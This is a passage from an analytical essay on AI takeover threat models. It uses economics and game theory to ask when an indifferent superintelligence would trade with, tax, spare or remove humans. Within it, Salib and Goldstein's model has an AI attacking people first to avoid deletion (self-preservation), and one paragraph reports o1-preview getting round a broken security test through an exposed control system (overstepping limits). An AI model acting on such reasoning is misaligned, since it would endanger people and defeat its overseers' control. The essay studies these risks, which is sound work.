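| Hours for 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But a Freedonian could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while a Sylvanian could make only 1.5. Hot dogs therefore have a lower opportunity cost in Sylvania, and both countries gain from trade at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

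In Yudkowsky's example, one hot dog trades for two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, for less work than it would need without trade.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if each country keeps its land and its workers survive. Suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farms and use the extra land to make its 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 20 hours. Conquest would then save Freedonia six hours, compared with one hour from trade. Freedonia does better by conquest if the fighting and guarding take less than five hours per batch. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native American land, which could be worth more to Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

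Comparative advantage also does not guarantee the weaker party a living. Sylvania may always be able to sell a hot dog at some price, but that price may be too low to feed the person who made it. After tractors arrived, American farmers could have found some work for every horse, but often not enough to pay for its feed.

Another difficulty is that an AI could copy itself. Freedonia buys hot dogs because its workers have limited hours, and an hour spent on hot dogs can't be spent on buns. If Freedonia could add a worker for the price of a little electricity, it would have no reason to pay Sylvania more than that. Human work would keep a higher price only while chips, power or something else limited the number of copies.

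### When trade pays better than clearing

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that an AI's likelihood of attacking people depends on how much it expects to gain from an attack, allowing for the chance of failure, compared with cooperation. He suggested building AIs whose demands for resources would be easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI could gain by attacking and by cooperating.

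None of these writers gives the condition below, which is a new combination of their arguments with Swanson's comparison for wild species. Self-interest will spare a weaker party through trade only if

S − D ≥ R − C

Here S is the value of the weaker party's services to the stronger party, and D is the cost of dealing with the weaker party, including its pay. R is what the weaker party's resources would earn in another use, and C is the cost of removing it. Trade must also be no worse than doing nothing, so S − D cannot be negative.

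Suppose a mining company could hire the people of a village or dig up the land under it, and no law or scruple restrains the company. The table gives three possible sets of values, in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Trade | Neglect | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the villagers' work (S) | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of dealing with them (D) | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| **Gain from trade (S − D)** | **40** | **−20** | **40** |
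| Value of the land as a mine (R) | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Cost of removing them (C) | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| **Gain from clearing (R − C)** | **20** | **−20** | **60** |

In the trade column, the company hires the villagers. In the neglect column, it would lose money by either hiring or removing them, so it stays away, and the villagers are safe until the land becomes more valuable or removal becomes cheaper. In the clearing column, the villagers are as useful as in the trade column, but there is more ore under their houses, so the company removes them.

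The villagers might save themselves by working for less. If their pay makes up $50,000 of the cost of dealing with them, accepting $30,000 instead would make trade as profitable as clearing. But if they need $40,000 to live on, no wage will satisfy both sides.

A more patient company has more reason to remove the villagers, because it pays for the removal once and can use the land indefinitely. Suppose the $30,000 a year is the interest, at 10 per cent, on a single cost of $300,000. At 2 per cent the interest would be only $6,000, so the gain from clearing in the trade column would rise from $20,000 to $44,000, and the company would clear the village after all. This is the reverse of the case of Clark's whales, which were worse off when interest rates were high. For a superintelligence that expected to last for millions of years, even a very expensive removal might amount to a small yearly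 cost.

### Grace's ants

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending cracks, chasing pests off crops and checking behind walls for smoke (Grace, 2023). People could not get most of this work by force, because killing ants yields only their dirt and some crumbs. Grace therefore thinks that people misunderstand ants when they doubt that an AI would trade with humans and, as they often do, point out that humans do not trade with ants.

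She also estimates what a colony would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a small animal's carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, they carry off about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria's floor collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

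She argues that people don't trade with ants because people cannot tell ants what they want, or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts or the memory to keep a promise. Even a very simple agreement would help both sides. If people could ask ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, people would save themselves the trouble of killing them.

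Grace concludes that an AI would not be in the position we are in with ants, because it could talk to people. Language greatly reduces D, the cost of dealing with the weaker party, but it does not ensure that S, the value of the services, stays high. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that people will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AIs might become very powerful well before then, in which case people could remain useful to them in many small ways for a while.

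A stronger objection, from Soares, is that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He thinks a big reason people have not done this to cows is that they cannot yet build anything more useful from the same materials, though factory-grown meat may change that. A commenter on Grace's essay similarly pointed out that people bred wolves into dogs instead of bargaining with them. Trade would therefore protect people only while they were better partners than any replacement an AI could make, after allowing for the resources needed to make it.

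Soares's objection is convincing for an AI that can build almost anything, but much less so for one that still depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Killing those people would cut off its supplies before it had built replacements for them. It is uncertain how long the AI would depend on people, but robots that could do their jobs would shorten that time.

Commenters also questioned whether the stronger side would pay for something it could get by a threat. One imagined ants telling a householder that poisoning them would cost $20 but that they would leave for $1. Both sides would gain from that deal, but a householder who could convincingly threaten to poison the ants might get them to leave for nothing. Another commenter thought most people would treat the ants' offer as extortion. Some commenters added that ants might take the payment and come back, and that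 a few humans would probably sabotage any deal with an AI. Both problems would make dealing less attractive compared with removal.

In a later discussion, a defender of trade used mosquitoes to argue that removing a weaker party is not always easier than trading with it. Exterminating mosquitoes would be very difficult and might damage the environment, while supplying them with blood from farm animals would be fairly easy if they could agree to stop biting people. Better technology might make extermination easier, but it might also make blood easier to supply, so greater power does not by itself make extermination the better option. This is a good reply to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak. It offers less protection to humans dealing with AI, though, because mosquitoes occupy little that humans want. Humans use land, water and energy, and an AI that paid them to stay out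 of its way would still have to do without whatever they kept.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky was answering people who want to speed up AI development and who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. It could leave a hole so that some light still reached Earth. The share of its energy that it would give up is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit:

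πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With an Earth radius (r) of 6,400 kilometres and a distance to the Sun (d) of 150 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Offering him a biscuit in return would not help much, because even if he wanted one enough to pay $77, he could buy it elsewhere for less. Similarly, an AI would have no reason to trade the sunlight for human goods if it could use that sunlight to make better goods itself.

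The argument depends on at least one AI wanting nearly all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely because companies profit from AIs that keep working on hard problems and will replace any AI that is too easygoing. He also thinks an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious helper to save itself effort.

His example of an AI that does not give up is OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. In a security test, it had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found an unprotected control system, and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the secret it was looking for. This is evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence and unexpected methods, but not unlimited appetite, since the testers had set the task and it ended when the model found the secret.

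If an AI wants all the energy it can get, Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that the size of the solar system will protect people from an AI that does not care about them, because an indifferent agent has no reason to accept even a tiny loss. The argument does not show that an AI will be indifferent. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, and that his willingness matters far more than his wealth. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, but he defends that belief elsewhere.

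He adds that if an AI did care about people, they would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes far more, because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them, but people already grow it with the sunlight Earth receives. In his reply to Soares, Christiano drew a more hopeful conclusion from such small numbers, arguing that even a slight concern for people could be reason enough for an AI to give up so little.

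## Models in which an AI trades instead of stealing, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 a few legal scholars and economists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when an AI with no concern for people would still deal with them peacefully. In their models, such an AI has good reasons to trade with people, or to steal only a little from them, as long as it wants something that living people produce. Those reasons are much weaker for an AI that could put the same land and energy to better use without people.

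### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a contest between humanity and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those people want it to have. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, first circulated the article in 2024. They argue that present law pushes the two sides towards war. An AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it at will. The company would usually want to, because a replacement that shares 80 per cent of the company's goals is worth more to it than an AI that shares 40 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its own goals once deleted, so it has a reason to disable people first. Threatening to punish it would achieve little, since it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

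In the model, each side either attacks (tries to disempower the other permanently) or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and humanity's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

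In this model, an AI that ignores people does them no harm. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, also counts indifference among the outcomes that would not be catastrophic. That is reasonable when both agents are powerful enough to defend their own ground, but the builder who buried the fox's burrow was also indifferent to the fox. The model's payoffs cover an AI that seizes what people own or removes them as a threat, but not one that destroys what people live on while doing something else.

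### Many small contracts

Banning companies from deleting AIs would not reliably end the dilemma. Suppose a company may still make an AI work for human purposes, and the ban raises the AI's payoff from obeying to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI will obey, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no way of dividing it satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because the AI's gains from it come at their expense.

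A treaty in which each side promised not to attack would be no better, since after a war no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time. Both sides gain from such a contract, and it is small enough for a court to enforce.

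If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to keep trading. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. They therefore suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak, as a sign that people mean to cooperate. They would not give AIs rights to privacy or to copy or improve themselves, because any of these could upset the balance of power.

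They support the idea with evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, researchers gave Israelis Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have had less violence between the two groups. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. But in these cases neither side could easily replace the other, so they are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

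### What the count of exchanges leaves out

The figure of 1,667 depends on the model's questionable rule that an attacker's total is 5,000 however long it has already traded, as if the attack wiped out its earlier gains. An AI that kept those gains could trade 1,000 times, earn 3,000, and then attack for another 5,000. Its best choice at any moment depends on whether future trade is worth more than an attack, regardless of past exchanges.

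The value of future trade depends on the AI's patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 to the AI only if its discount factor, δ, is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, the AI must discount the future by less than about 24 per cent a year, which seems likely enough. If they trade once a year, the rate must be below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. But if δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough.

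A more serious gap is that the model treats victory as a one-time prize, while trade brings gains every round. An AI that seized the world's power stations could keep using them. If they earned it 4 a round and trade earned it 3, it would do better by attacking, however long the game lasted.

### Work for people

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Swaps of land and materials end once each side has what it values most, so long-run protection depends on human labour staying useful. They expect people to remain better than AIs at some jobs for a while. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what an AI is short of.

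Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and does every job better than people can. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to look after its servers so that it doesn't have to use chips to control repair robots. It can pay them in food or medicine, which people need and which don't use up its chips. But if it is short of energy, every worker uses up some of the energy it needs. In that case, Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

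They add that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors and no longer be short of energy. But it could also build more chip factories, which need land, minerals and power. A shortage of chips would protect people only while chips were hard to make. The waste heat from enough reactors could also make Earth uninhabitable.

Pay is another problem. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that human wages might become too low to live on once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any human job, becomes available. This could happen if AI workers multiplied faster than the machines and buildings they worked with. In a standard economic model, wages are proportional to

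(K / L)^α

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and α is usually about one-third. If L grows a hundredfold and K only tenfold, wages fall by about 54 per cent unless better technology makes up for it.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to win a war while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do that. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and make them report how they use computing power, to keep weaker AIs from becoming that powerful by growing rich.

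Property rights might also help limit side effects. An AI that owns nothing cannot pay damages, but one with assets could be held liable for its pollution, as the rancher in Coase's example was for trampled crops. The law could then restrain even an AI that wanted nothing from the people it harmed, as long as it could not defy the courts.

### Thompson's robbers

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that can buy or steal people's zinc to make paperclips. He first assumes that courts can punish the AI, then removes people's defences one at a time.

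While governments can still punish the AI, it will buy rather than steal if the threat of punishment is credible. People will carry out the threat only if punishing a theft costs them less than putting up with it. If a theft does $100 million of damage, they will spend $60 million to punish it, but not $150 million. Thompson extends this to pollution, which he likens to stealing clean air or water. A fine can deter both a polluter and a thief, so this part of his argument best covers incidental displacement.

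In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people can move their mines and factories to the territory of a rival that takes less. To keep them, a patient AI will take only part of what they make. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The threat of leaving restrains the AI because it loses income when people go. It would not restrain an AI that wanted only their land.

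### Taxation by a patient monopolist

If there is nowhere to flee, Thompson argues that a patient AI will still leave people enough to keep them working. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a bandit who settles down to rule a territory may tax its inhabitants instead of plundering them. In the model, stealing everything brings S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Taxing brings T every year. The AI will tax if

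δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what it gains this year by stealing instead of taxing. The left side is how much the proceeds from stealing will fall between this year and next, discounted by one year.

If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 40, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 0.75. An AI that values next year's zinc at three-quarters or more of this year's will tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because it can keep backup copies of itself and so has a very long future to consider.

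All of this depends on his assumption that T is larger than s, meaning the AI always earns more from taxing people than from what is left after robbing them. The last column of the table adds a case he does not consider, in which the AI takes the 100, removes the people at no cost, and itself uses their land and mines to earn 60 a year.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of stealing | Value of replacing the humans |
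|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 640 |

Replacing the humans is the most profitable choice in every row. If s is 60 instead of 20, Thompson's condition requires a discount factor of at least 1.5, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. So no amount of patience protects people whose land earns more without them, and a more patient AI gains more by replacing them.

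People may not be removed if removing them costs the AI something. Suppose removal costs 200, all in the first year. The AI will then steal if its discount factor is below 0.75, tax if it is between 0.75 and 0.875, and replace the humans if it is higher. A discount factor of 0.875 corresponds to an interest rate of about 14 per cent. Greater patience protects people up to that point, but beyond it leads to their removal, as it did for the villagers living above the ore.

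Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that people will remain worth taxing. But the assumption also requires that the land and energy people need would earn less in any other use.

Thompson also argues that a patient AI would keep its pollution at a sustainable level. This follows if the pollution reduces the taxes the AI collects, but an AI that collects nothing from people would not lose revenue when pollution made them ill.

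People who survive as taxpayers could still have grim lives. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner may give slaves food, healthcare and education if this makes them more productive. He sees this as some protection against pointless cruelty, though farm animals have the same protection.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc from people, so it has no reason to care about their future output. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in nineteenth-century west central Africa. Travelling middlemen were often strong enough to plunder villages in the interior. Villagers could protect themselves by keeping few goods on hand and asking for payment before they collected ivory, rubber or beeswax. A middleman could not steal what nobody had yet gathered, so he did better to pay in advance.

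People facing the AI could similarly produce only what they needed to live on until it paid them. The AI must then choose between leaving them alone and paying now for zinc it will get later. If leaving them alone is worth 50 to it and the zinc is worth 60, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at five-sixths or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise it will leave them at subsistence. The threat also works only if everyone keeps to it, since anyone who stockpiles zinc gives the AI something to steal.

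This is a clever defence against robbery, because people can withhold their work even when they cannot defend their property. But it protects only what depends on their work, so the AI could take the mine and run it with its own robots. Thompson's AI also leaves people their land when it ignores them, but an AI that wanted the land for something else would take it.

### Bribing an AI that wants nothing

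Thompson concludes by considering an AI that is indifferent to what people own, perhaps because it can supply itself with everything it needs. He accepts that its activities might do people great harm. Citing Coase, he suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage if the deal were cheap enough to define and enforce. He adds that people would have more incentive to find a way to pay if the harm were greater.

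But an occupant with an incentive to pay may not have the means. The occupant who owned only 5 could not have bought off an agent that stood to gain 30, however much the occupant would have lost.

The assumption of indifference makes the problem worse, because people cannot bribe an AI with property it does not want. If it does want their property, it may be strong enough to take it, just as one of Coase's bargainers could take the other's money if nobody protected it. The best reply is that people could offer future work, which the AI cannot steal in advance. That might be enough if preventing the harm took the AI very little effort and people could do at least one thing it valued. It fails if the AI can meet all its needs with less effort by itself than by trading with people.

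### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, has argued online that a misaligned AGI would probably prefer a negotiated settlement with humans to a war, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than compromise would. He notes that rational parties usually go to war because they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises, or want something they cannot divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AGI. Supporters of this view add that an AI could get rich legally without the risk that someone would discover its plans for a takeover.

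Barnett does not claim that a settlement is certain. He has put the chance that misaligned AGI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming that AI transforms the world this century.

Critics reply that people may get very little from a settlement. The AI will not accept less than it expects to gain from war, so the most it will leave to people is

(1 − p)V + c

where V is the value of everything in dispute, p is the AI's chance of winning and c is what a war would cost it on average. Once victory is certain, people can get no more than it would cost to remove them. Anderson and McChesney's settlers reasoned in the same way when better rifles lowered the price they would pay for land.

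*Agenda*, a 2026 proposal for making deals with misaligned AIs, considers an AI that is 99.9 per cent sure of winning a war against people. The AI offers them 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe and keeps the rest. *Agenda* calls this outcome a catastrophic failure, but still better than a war people would almost certainly lose.

A thousandth of Earth would be too little for humanity to live on, although a thousandth of the universe would be more than enough. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4 per cent of the world's land. They would need it from the beginning, when an AI in a hurry to expand would have the most use for it. A promise of distant galaxies would not give them anywhere to live in the meantime.

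Barnett may also be too confident about the causes of war. People might overrate their chances of winning, as settlers and Native nations sometimes did, and demand more than the AI would offer. The AI could demonstrate its strength, but the demonstration might do serious damage or show people how to defend themselves. The AI's promises are a harder problem because its power may keep growing. Suppose that removing people would use up 5 units of its resources this year and 1 unit next year. It might agree to leave them 5 units now, but next year it would have a reason to cut their share to 1, and no court could stop it.

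Settlement offers the least protection against incidental displacement. An AI that planned to kill people would have to pay for weapons and risk defeat. An AI that poisoned people by running its factories might spend nothing extra, so their only leverage would be the damage they could do to the factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. That threat would work only while the AI depended on chip plants that people could reach, and it would give even an indifferent AI a reason to disarm people first.

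## The small cost of sparing humanity, 2023 to 2026

In a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that an AI that cared about people only slightly might spare them, because it would gain so little by killing them. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. An AI that gave people no weight at all would still displace them for a gain that small.

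### A month's delay

To spare people, an AI would mainly have to expand more slowly. Christiano thought that an AI building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

A rough calculation shows why such a delay would matter so little to a patient AI. Space is expanding, so even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. When the radius of a sphere shrinks slightly, its volume shrinks by three times that proportion, so a year's delay loses

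3 / 16,500,000,000

or about one part in 5.5 billion of everything within reach. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion.

A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano argued that most societies would spend far more than that on many minor causes, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He also thought that guarding against human resistance would take much less than a trillionth of a powerful AI's resources. This answers Soares's point that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, at least once the AI is powerful enough.

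Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which a few days' lead could win one side a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill people because it could not control them in any other way, and some AIs might be in a hurry or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing people for resources because it did not care about them at all.

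### Greenblatt's figures

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 per cent of people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He also divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
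| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The causes of extinction have a combined probability of roughly 25 per cent. Greenblatt thinks that if humanity avoids extinction, about 35 per cent of people would still die on average. That adds about another 25 percentage points (0.75 × 35), which brings the expected share of people who die to about 50 per cent.

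Deaths from industrial expansion are incidental displacement, and here Greenblatt relies on the AIs caring slightly about people. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these give about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then lowers his estimate of the danger somewhat because some AIs might care much more, or might not want to expand quickly.

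An AI could have reasons other than kindness to spare humanity. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might also take part in what philosophers call acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants because they expect the other to reason the same way. Both ideas are very speculative, and Greenblatt does not defend them in detail.

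### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt thinks slight concern would do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself, because an AI still fighting for control may have much more at stake than a billionth of its resources. It would also be too weak to outweigh an active wish to harm people. Even against industrial expansion, he lists three conditions in which it could fail:

- the AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a month's worth of distant galaxies;
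- several AIs are racing one another and cannot agree to slow down;
- the AI makes a mistake, or never gets round to such a small priority.

An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of the value of its plans by waiting a month, more than 200 million times the patient AI's loss of one part in 66 billion. In the examples of the mining company and the zinc monopolist, patience made an agent with no concern for people more likely to remove them, but a patient agent with a little concern would lose less by sparing them. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and readier to accept deals.

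An AI that cared very slightly about people might also do very little for them. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping only digital copies of people's minds might take about a trillionth. An AI trying to use the fewest resources could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and let their bodies die.

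### Disagreement about the numbers

Soares had argued in his original post that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. In his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he would still count replacing people with an improved imitation as killing them. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to keep people alive. Replacing the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation with 15 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works to 12 per cent, so most of the disagreement comes from a single guess about what AIs would want.

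Another critic accepted more of Greenblatt's reasoning but expected about 89 per cent of people to die after a takeover. He thought people would fight back once they saw the oceans starting to boil, and would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He compared this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share. Greenblatt later put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35 per cent, higher than his earlier estimate.

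The two sides may also mean different things by slight concern. Suppose an AI could reach ten billion galaxies but would have to give up one of them to spare people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would give up as many as ten galaxies, so it would spare people. An AI that valued people as much as half a galaxy would keep the galaxy instead, even though it is only a ten-billionth of the AI's resources. With more resources, the first AI would give up more galaxies for people, but the second would still give up no more than half of one.

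Greenblatt has the first kind of concern in mind. People often set aside part of their income for good causes and give more as they get richer. His critics doubt that an AI would divide its resources like this, because it could do better by its own standards if it put every galaxy to the use it valued most. A weakness of the argument from low cost is that it depends on how a superintelligence would choose, and nobody has evidence about that.

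### Conservation with alterations

In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would probably have strange desires of its own and no drive to preserve nature. They add that even such a drive might not help people much, because human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention, and many people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

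The frog is an imperfect example of neglect. Both species of gastric-brooding frog disappeared in the 1980s, probably because of a fungal disease that scientists did not identify until the late 1990s, so more public affection might not have saved them. But the comparison also includes species that people would want to change. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their hosts' flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who could alter the flies to cause less pain would do so rather than preserve them unchanged. An AI might similarly keep humans but remove their loneliness or their music.

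In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there are many ways to care about people, few of which would give them good lives. They illustrate this with an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might fix people's values for ever as they were in the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that greatly outnumber humans.

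This is a convincing reason not to expect a good life from slight concern, but a less convincing reason to expect death, since a conservationist who improved the screwworm would not have wiped it out. The outcome depends largely on whether the AI cares about humans as interesting objects or about what the existing humans want. Christiano thinks people care a little about what even cows want, and that AIs trained on human writing could acquire this kind of concern too. An AI that had it would have a reason not to remove anyone's loneliness without asking. Greenblatt counts drastic changes made without consent as deaths, so his figures already include some of these outcomes.

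### What people spend on nature

How humans conserve nature is the best available test of whether a powerful agent's slight concern protects weaker ones. *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (Milton, 2026) reports a United Nations estimate that governments and companies spent $220 billion, about 0.2 per cent of world income, on protecting, restoring and managing nature in 2023. Narrower definitions give lower totals. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, cites estimates from $78 billion to $143 billion a year, or roughly 0.07 to 0.13 per cent of world income. Even the lowest of these shares is hundreds of millions of times larger than the trillionth in Christiano's argument.

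By comparison, spending that harms nature totals $7.3 trillion, about 7 per cent of world income. This money pays for energy, food, roads and buildings. The harm is mostly a by-product, and very little of the money is spent on destruction for its own sake.

The OECD's *The biodiversity finance landscape and policy context* cites an estimate that species are going extinct at 35 times the natural rate. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that conservation work was notably insufficient or absent for 58 per cent of threatened land species, though some local projects may be missing from the databases it used.

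This is partly because giving much of the world's farmland back to nature would cost people far more than 0.2 per cent of their income. An AI that could spare people with a billionth of its resources would face a much easier choice, so the human record does not show that slight concern would be too little to protect them.

But the price cannot be the whole explanation. The United Nations estimate puts the spending needed by 2030 at $571 billion a year, which is only 0.5 per cent of world income. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues that the world has more than enough money to conserve threatened species, and that small grants to local groups could fund much of the work cheaply.

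The money does not arrive partly because few people think about most species. Spending favours appealing animals, and *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes research by Bellon, who found that a species' online popularity affected its funding from US agencies more than its official priority did. People who would gladly pay a few cents to save a snail may never hear that it is in danger. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities, because the effort of organising anything outweighs the benefit. An AI with more attention to spare might act on such priorities more often.

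People also disagree about whether to save the species closest to extinction, the most distinctive ones, or those they can save most cheaply. *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* treats these different priorities as reasonable but describes the amount of funding as a social and political decision. Ranchers and city dwellers may both value nature and still want opposite things done about wolves. A single AI would not need to win a vote, although its own desires could conflict in similar ways.

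People who agree on the goal, like the households beside the polluted river, may still leave others to pay for it. Governments had agreed to submit new national plans for nature by October 2024, but according to the OECD, only 101, about half, had done so by May 2026. And even if most landowners in a district leave the last marsh alone, a single owner can drain it. The same problem could arise among AIs.

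### Nine AIs out of ten

Suppose ten AIs run the world's industry, each using 2 trillion watts. If they all double their energy use every year, their waste heat will dangerously overheat Earth in about nine years, as in the earlier example of fusion-powered factories. If nine of them care enough about people to stop growing but the tenth continues, Earth will reach the same temperature after about twelve and a half years, a little over three years later.

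The nine therefore have to stop the tenth quickly. If their own energy use does not grow, the tenth will be using more than all nine combined in just over three years.

How hard it is to stop the tenth AI depends on what it would gain. Say each AI has a million units of resources, keeping Earth livable takes 1 unit from each, and each of the other nine would give up 3 units to save people. If the tenth would lose only its 1 unit by holding back, the others can together give it 2 units and everyone is satisfied, as in Coase's examples.

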